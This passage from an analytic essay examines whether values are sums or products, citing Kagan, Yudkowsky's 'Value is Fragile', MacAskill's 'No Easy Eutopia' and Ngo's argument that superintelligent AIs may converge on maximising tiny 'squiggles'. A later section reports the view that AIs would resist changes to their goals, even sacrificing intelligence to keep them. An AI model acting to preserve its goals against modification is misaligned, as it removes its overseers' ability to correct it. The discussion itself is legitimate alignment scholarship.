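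Kagan objects to the third step, which would be true if the wrongness of an act were a sum with a separate term for each feature, because each feature would then make the same difference in every case. But one pair of cases can't show that wrongness is a sum, just as the writer can't show that sales always add 4 by considering one mediocre novel.

One of Kagan's counterexamples is self-defence. Killing an innocent person usually seems worse than letting one die. But if an attacker is trying to kill someone, the victim may push him into a pit, and this seems no less acceptable than failing to warn him that he is about to fall into it. If we give each act a number for how wrong it is, the pattern might look like this:

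| | Letting die | Killing | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An innocent person | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| An attacker, in self-defence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No sum fits this table. Self-defence seems to multiply the wrongness by zero rather than take a fixed amount off it.

A defender of contrast arguments can reply that two acts may both be acceptable even if there is more to say against one of them. Suppose that wrongness is a sum in which letting someone die adds 4, killing adds 10, and saving one's own life from an attacker subtracts 12, and that an act is wrong only if its total is above 0. Letting the attacker die then scores 4 − 12 = −8 and killing him scores 10 − 12 = −2. Both acts are acceptable, although killing still scores 6 more than letting die.

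We can test this reply by making the threat smaller. Suppose the attacker would only break the victim's arm, and preventing this subtracts 7 from an act's wrongness. Failing to warn the attacker about the pit then scores −3 and pushing him into it scores 3, so only failing to warn him is acceptable. If preventing the broken arm instead multiplied the wrongness by ½, the scores would be 2 and 5, and both acts would be wrong. The verdict from subtracting seems at least as plausible as the one from multiplying, so the original case is weak evidence against a sum.

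Contrast arguments also don't need to assume additivity if their conclusions are modest. If killing is worse than letting die in one pair of cases, then the difference sometimes matters, and if it is no worse in another pair, then the difference doesn't always matter. An argument needs additivity only to generalize from one pair to every case.

### Values that depend on every ingredient

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed that the future could lose almost all its value if the mind shaping it lacked just one of the things people care about. He gave three main examples:

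- A mind with no sense of boredom might replay one excellent experience until the end of time.
- A mind that cared about feelings but not about what they refer to might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.
- A mind that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky didn't think every such loss would be fatal, only that more than one could be.

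The claim that losing one ingredient would destroy nearly all of a future's value assumes very strong complementarity. Suppose a future with ten ingredients, including novelty, is worth 100. If value is a sum and each ingredient contributes 10, the future without novelty is worth 90. If novelty is essential, that future is worth about 0, so restoring novelty adds about 100, although novelty would be worth nothing without the other nine.

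The claim assumes that the mind would produce little or none of the ingredient it doesn't value, and that the other ingredients are worth little without it. The first assumption is about optimisation rather than complements. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising a score that omits a feature can lead to disaster even when value is a sum.

The first assumption can fail if the missing ingredient is a by-product of something else. In a reply to *On the fragility of values*, one reader pointed out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it. The post argued that values are reasonably robust once someone has fully spelled them out. For example, suppose a mind maximises U + W, where U is the true value and W is a mistaken addition that can vary by at most 1 point. The outcome it chooses can score at most 1 point higher on W than the outcome that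 is best for U, so it can score at most 1 point lower on U. Leaving out an essential ingredient could do much more harm than this small error.

People disagree about the second assumption, which is a judgement about value. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or perfect experiences that have no contact with reality. They presumably don't think that losing novelty or contact with reality would make the future nearly worthless. If a future of repeated bliss is worth 60 out of 100, novelty still matters a great deal, but value is much less fragile than Yudkowsky thought.

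Carlsmith also reports the researcher Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific ways for values to differ slightly, and don't show that any small difference would be disastrous. According to Carlsmith, the closest thing to a general argument is that two similar measures of value may agree in familiar cases but diverge when a powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of possibilities. He doesn't consider this airtight, since it needs an explanation of when and why they would diverge.

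### The value of the future as a product

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the value of humanity's future may be the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future could then fall far short of the best because it lacks just one of them, as with happy and free clones, who lack diversity, or a wide variety of happy drones, who lack autonomy.

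If five factors each score 0.8, their average is 0.8, but their product is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. A single low score reduces the product even more. *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's simple model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With N factors, the expected average is always 0.5, but the expected product is 2⁻ᴺ. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as good as the best feasible one, which in this example is the future at the 99.9th percentile. We can compare the two formulas for five factors:

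| | Average | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Value at the 99.9th percentile | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Chance of a mostly great future | 69% | 1.6% |

A sum of logarithms would rank these futures in the same order as the product, so the difference between the columns depends on the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the scale by gambles, with extinction at 0. If a perfect score on every factor is worth 1, the product implies that a gamble with a 40% chance of a perfect future and a 60% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed 0.8 on all five factors. Under the average, the gamble is better only if the chance of a perfect future is above 80%. Anyone who would reject the gamble at 40% has a reason to reject the product.

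One argument for the multiplicative model uses the example of someone whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. This person's well-being may be closer to that of a typical life than to that of the best lives. But a sum with a large weight on pain could give the same result. To show that the factors multiply, we would need to know that pain lowers well-being more in an otherwise good life than in an otherwise bad one.

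The health studies described earlier found this pattern, which is some evidence for a product. But the factor for the worst level of vision was well above 0, so blindness lowered a person's score without reducing it to 0. If each of the five factors could fall no lower than 0.5, the expected product would rise from 0.03 to 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24.

The result also depends on how many factors we count. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. In the simple model, about 66 factors are enough to produce that figure. Splitting each of five factors into two would lower the expected value from 0.03 to 0.001 without changing the future itself. The expected value is higher if the factors rise and fall together. For five factors that always have the same score, it is 1/6 rather than 0.03.

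A small target isn't necessarily hard to hit, since people may aim at it. Forethought's companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

Another objection is that some goods can make up for others. A future with little diversity might be as good as a varied one if it contained many more happy lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss views that put a ceiling on value. On such views, a civilisation could approach the ceiling by using more resources, even inefficiently. They find that how easily it could get close depends on how the view combines good and bad things.

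To see why, suppose that x flourishing star systems are worth 1 − e⁻ˣ, which approaches 1 as x grows, and that x systems full of suffering are as bad as x flourishing ones are good. One flourishing system is then worth about 0.63. A civilisation that fills 10²² systems, with suffering in one of them, gets almost 1 for the good systems and −0.63 for the bad one, for a total of about 0.37. But if we subtract the bad system from the good ones before applying the formula, the total is almost 1.

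The additive method is less forgiving because it gives good and bad things separate terms. Once the term for good things is near its ceiling, adding more of them can't make up for anything bad. If we subtract the bad from the good first, the two interact, and more good can always make up for some bad.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find the more forgiving method hard to accept. Under it, if the suffering in a million galaxies exactly cancels the flourishing in others, adding one utopia around a single star turns a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. But the additive method has an equally strange result. A civilisation with one flourishing system and no suffering is worth 0.63, while one with nearly 10²² flourishing systems and a single bad one is worth only 0.37.

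## Do simple goals tend to be sums?

Whether the value of the future is a sum or a product is a question about what is good. Ngo's argument, the source of the novel example, is instead about which goals an AI is likely to have. Its conclusion is that very intelligent AIs may come to want the universe filled with copies of some tiny pattern, partly because the simplest goals are sums. Ngo offered it as his own version of an argument by Yudkowsky, and said he wasn't claiming to endorse it or that Yudkowsky would.

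### From compression to squiggles

Ngo starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to find and use patterns. Someone who recognises a cat in a picture can remember "a cat on a sofa" and a few odd details, instead of the colour of every pixel. Compression programs save space similarly. Ngo infers that as AIs become more intelligent, they will face strong pressure to compress their representations of the world. An AI also has to represent its goals, so he expects the same pressure to simplify them.

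He thinks the simplest goals tend to split into separate parts, because an agent can evaluate each part without tracking how it interacts with the others. He also thinks they tend to be broad in scope. For example, "as many squiggles as possible" is simpler than "as many squiggles as possible in this room", which adds a limit. (A squiggle is a small pattern that means nothing to humans, such as a molecule of a certain shape.) If greater intelligence keeps simplifying goals, and the simplest goals are like this, the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs will converge on making squiggles.

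Ngo saw a human parallel in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter in the end. Someone who took this view to its limit would fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Ngo claimed that sympathy for the view is strongly correlated with intelligence, which he found somewhat worrying. Commenters replied that few philosophers hold it in its pure form, and that we can't infer much about far more intelligent minds from differences between humans. Ngo accepted that most people who call themselves hedonistic utilitarians aren't fully committed, but he thought it striking that they care about hedonium at all. The parallel is weak evidence for a trend in AIs, since it rests on the stated views of a few people.

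### Where the small scale comes from

Adding up features doesn't by itself favour small things. The value of a novel can be 3 + 4 + 5 even though one of the features, beauty, is a property of the whole book. A commenter made a similar point about image-recognition networks, whose later stages detect large and complicated things such as dogs. A goal could be a sum of scores for features like these. Ngo replied that the representation of a dog should include the representations of fur, a nose and so on, which means it isn't simple. On his view, a goal with complex features isn't simple just because its formula is short.

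A goal that is a sum over tiny regions of space can value only small-scale patterns. Suppose we divide the universe into tiny cells, score each cell's contents by the same rule, regardless of what is in the other cells, and add up the scores. Freedom and justice then don't count, because no cell is big enough to contain them. The same pattern scores highest in every cell, so an AI that could arrange matter freely would put that pattern everywhere.

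Filling every cell with the best pattern is optimal even if the scores aren't added. If the best pattern scores 10, three cells filled with it have a sum of 30, a product of 1,000 and a minimum of 10, and no other arrangement does better on any of these measures. This holds whenever each cell has its own score and raising one score never makes the whole worse. The formula for combining the scores starts to matter when the cells compete for resources, as the writer's features competed for the same twelve months.

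Yudkowsky gave a different explanation in a comment on Ngo's post. Many goals give one point for each thing of some kind, so you get the most points by making each thing as small as possible while it still counts. With 1,000 kilograms of material, an AI could make a thousand one-kilogram clocks or a million one-gram clocks. Diminishing returns wouldn't change this, because the square root of the number of clocks is also higher with a million clocks than with a thousand.

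But Yudkowsky said his case didn't depend on smallness. An AI that built giant mechanical clocks would be just as bad, as long as the clocks had no value even from a very broad-minded point of view. When Ngo pressed him for a number, he guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He added that he had never considered the question before and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

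Yudkowsky's argument also doesn't depend on the AI's goals being simple. He said it wouldn't shock him if they were far more complicated than human ones. Training might produce preferences faster than evolution did, and many of them might survive when the AI reflected on what it wanted, though he thought this second step much less likely. In February 2026 Ngo noted that Yudkowsky disagrees with Ngo's emphasis on compression. Objections to the compression argument therefore don't affect most of Yudkowsky's case.

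### Risk aversion and possible worlds

Ngo suggested that risk aversion might stop a goal from decomposing over possible worlds. A commenter corrected him, because ordinary risk aversion is compatible with a sum over worlds. Suppose the value of a novel is √s, where s is the number of copies sold in tens of thousands. A plan with an even chance of selling no copies or 160,000 is worth

½√0 + ½√16 = 2

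Selling 40,000 copies for certain is also worth √4 = 2. This writer is risk-averse and would accept a guaranteed 40,000 copies in place of an average of 80,000, but the value of the plan is still a sum with one term for each world.

The commenter named the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory as one where the sum can fail, because the weight of a world can depend on how it ranks against the others. For example, a cautious writer facing three equally likely worlds might give a weight of 5/9 to the worst, 3/9 to the middle one and 1/9 to the best. (These weights come from squaring the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome.) The writer is choosing between a safe book and a bold one, and the choice makes no difference in World 3.

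| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected value | Value with Buchak's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe book | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Bold book | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.11 |
| Safe book, film deal in World 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 5.33 | 3.78 |
| Bold book, film deal in World 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 | 4.44 |

In a sum over worlds, World 3 adds the same amount to both books' expected values, so the bold book's is 1.33 higher with or without the film deal. With Buchak's weights, the writer prefers the safe book if there is no film deal in World 3 and the bold book if there is.

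Ordinary risk aversion can still stop value from being a sum over regions of space, even when it is a sum over worlds. Suppose an AI values each world at the square root of the total number of squiggles in it. The value of a gamble is a sum over worlds, but the value of a world is not a sum over its regions, because squiggles in one region reduce the value that squiggles in another add. The AI would still want as many squiggles as possible.

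### Are sums simpler than other formulas?

Ngo calls sums simple because they have no interactions to keep track of. A sum is much shorter than a full table of values, but a table is the longest way to write a goal down. It would be fairer to compare a sum with other short formulas, though this comparison isn't part of Ngo's argument.

A goal can be very short to state and still be very far from a sum. Once each feature has a score, "add the scores", "multiply the scores" and "take the lowest score" are about equally long. The goal "have an odd number of good features" doesn't need separate scores at all. With ten features, it still fits in one sentence, but writing it as a sum over combinations of features would take 1,023 nonzero terms.

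A short goal also needn't lead to endless copies. Compare "make as many patterns as possible" with "make as many *different* patterns as possible". One extra word turns a universe of identical squiggles into one where no two are alike. The second goal isn't a sum over small cells, because the value of a pattern depends on whether another cell already contains it. (A universe of different squiggles might be as worthless to us as a universe of identical ones, which is why Yudkowsky can do without the simplicity premise.)

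A better argument for sums is based on how easy a goal is to pursue. Suppose a writer can court either reviewers who like fashionable books or reviewers who dislike them, and can advertise to either kind of reader. The book's theme has an even chance of being in fashion when the book comes out. Courting the first group of reviewers brings good reviews if the theme is in fashion, and courting the second brings them if it isn't. Sales depend in the same way on which readers the writer advertises to.

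If the values of reviews and sales add up, every combination of choices is equally good, so the writer can make the two choices separately. If reviews and sales are substitutes, the writer has to make the choices together, because choosing the same side twice amounts to the earlier coin flip between both and neither, which is worse than choosing opposite sides and being sure of one. With a hundred features and two options for each, the writer has to assess only 200 options if the values add up, rather than about 10³⁰ combinations.

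*Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) adds a condition to expected utility theory that rules out only choices thought to be fundamentally hard to compute. Anyone who satisfies this condition and the usual axioms chooses as if by "choice bracketing", dividing a large decision into smaller ones and making each separately. If swapping the labels of the features also makes no difference, then under some further conditions the utility function has to be a sum. Without that symmetry, the features can interact in some ways, but the utility function still has to belong to a special class.

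A product of many feature scores is thus as short to write as a sum but can be much harder to maximise when the results are uncertain. This difficulty supports Ngo's conclusion about sums better than the length of the formula does. But it doesn't follow that an AI's goals will turn into sums. Camara also found that someone with limited computing power can be better off using rules of thumb that look irrational to an observer. A writer who values the product can use a rough method to find good combinations, without having to adopt a different goal that is easier to calculate.

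### Does compressing a goal change it?

The most persistent objection in the comments was that representing a goal more briefly doesn't change the goal. One commenter imagined a simple AI that has to choose a number from 1 to 10 and wants it to be 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A more intelligent version realises that it wants an even number. Its goal now takes less space to store, but it would accept the same numbers as before.

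Ngo replied that some goals don't survive a change in how an agent understands the world. Someone who thinks the earth is flat may want to reach its edge. To keep that goal after learning the earth is round, they would have to describe an imaginary world with different physics and faked photographs from space, which would make the goal very complicated. Ngo thinks it is more natural to adopt a nearby goal that is simple in the new terms, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles.

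He expects the same of concepts that turn out to be messy, though less strongly. People once thought air was a basic substance, but it is about 78% nitrogen and 21% oxygen. An agent with a goal about air now faces awkward questions, such as whether a slightly different mixture counts. It might avoid these by caring about gas in general.

The commenter accepted that different old goals could turn into the same new one, but still expected the change in any goal to be very small. The example of even numbers suggests a reason for the disagreement. From 1 to 10, the list and the rule pick out the same numbers. If someone offers 12, an AI with the list refuses it and an AI with the rule accepts it. Another commenter made the general point that compression preserves the structure of past data but is a much weaker guide to future data. How much a goal changes therefore depends on how many unfamiliar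 cases the agent meets, and a very capable AI might create many.

Even so, this kind of change needn't lead to a sum. "Gas", for example, is no more additive than "air". The writer with the eight values can store them exactly with the formula 3r + 4s + 5b − 2rs + 3rb, which takes five numbers. A sum would take slightly less space, but even the best-fitting sum puts two of the novels in the wrong order. A writer who wants to compress the values without losing anything would therefore keep the formula with interactions, and would use a sum only if they were willing to give up some of what they wanted.

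A comment on *On Goal-Models*, a later post about how agents represent what they want, compares a utility function to a table that lists an output for every input. It compares a goal-model, which is a picture of how the agent wants the world to be, to the program that produces the outputs. Two programs can produce the same table but respond differently when the agent discovers that something it cared about doesn't exist. The table has no entry for that case, but the program may contain reasons that suggest a replacement. On this view, the commenter who defended the even-number goal was thinking of the table, and Ngo was thinking of the program.

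Another objection is that more intelligent creatures seem to have more complex goals. A dog's goals seem more complex than a single-celled paramecium's, and a human's seem more complex still. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. An intelligent agent may store any one idea more compactly, but it also has ideas that a less intelligent agent lacks. Ngo's main evidence for the other side was his own experience of trying to simplify his moral goals in roughly the way he simplifies his beliefs. His critic instead reported appreciating complexity more deeply with each gain in wisdom.

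A further comment pointed out that a more intelligent agent should find new complex goals just as easily as new goals that are very simple. The comparison with animals isn't decisive, because evolution shaped their goals along with their intelligence, and nobody has observed one mind become vastly more intelligent while its goals were free to change.

### Would an AI keep the goals it has?

In a follow-up post, Ngo accepted that compressed representations can be slower to use. In principle, one could work out all of chemistry from the basic laws of physics, but the calculation would usually take far too long. Humans and language models therefore store huge numbers of facts that they would not need if they had unlimited time. He replaced the claim that intelligence compresses representations with the claim that it makes them more *systematic*, meaning that simple high-level principles could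 in theory generate the lower-level details.

His example is a park ranger who knows many facts about animals and then learns the theory of evolution. The ranger still remembers the facts, but can now organise them and make better guesses about new animals. This version of the argument is more plausible but gives less support to squiggles. Someone could organise their goals around a few general principles and still care about a beautiful novel, just as the ranger still knows about particular birds.

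Ngo gave two reasons to expect goals to become systematic as well. First, the line between goals and beliefs is blurred, since wanting something is close to believing that it would be good. Second, an agent that pursues its goals hard will keep meeting cases that its old categories don't cover. If it settles each one arbitrarily, its goals become more complicated, so it has a reason to look for general principles. Moral philosophers face the same choice when a strange example conflicts with their theory and they must either add an exception or accept the strange conclusion.

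The objection Ngo found most compelling was that AIs would try to stop their goals from changing. An AI that wants beautiful novels has a reason to avoid becoming an AI that wants squiggles, because fewer beautiful novels would then exist. It might even give up some intelligence to keep its present goals. Ngo called this an intuition, but unlike the hope that humans will prevent the change, it doesn't weaken as AIs become more capable.

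An AI that protects several goals at once may not end up with a sum either. Suppose Alice and Bob each want a prize that can't be divided, and they agree to let one agent act for both. If the agent adds up their utilities with equal weights, it is indifferent between giving the prize to Alice, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin. Alice and Bob might have wanted it to prefer the coin toss, because that is fair. But if the agent values the toss by summing over possible worlds, weighted by probability, the toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, so it can't rank above both.

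The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant has argued that rational agents should be able to commit to fairness in this way, and he rejects the axiom of expected utility theory that rules it out. A commenter objected that two merging AIs shouldn't settle for an arrangement if another would be better for both. That is a good reason to avoid waste, but the coin toss wastes nothing, because neither Alice nor Bob can have a better chance of the prize unless the other has a worse one.

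### Steering towards an ideal

*On Goal-Models* raises a more basic doubt about treating goals as formulas. Someone who wants to make a beautiful painting or a great cathedral may have an ideal in mind, including how all the parts fit together, without being able to score how far a given work falls short of it. The post compares this person to a rocket locked on to a target. The rocket keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects itself if it isn't, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

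This describes writing a novel better than it describes choosing which novel to write. Someone who can finish only one of two books has to decide which would be better. The post accepts a similar point about a school student who hopes to run a large company and must first choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed.

A goal can also be a sum when each feature has its own ideal level. For example, the value of a novel could be −(x − 7)² − (y − 5)², where x is how complicated the plot is and y is how long the book is. The value is no longer a sum if the best level of one feature depends on the other. Suppose a long novel needs a complicated plot and a short one needs a simple plot, so that the value is −(x − y)². If x and y start out equal, raising either one alone by one unit loses 1 point, but raising both by one unit loses nothing. The two changes are therefore complements, with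 an interaction of +2.
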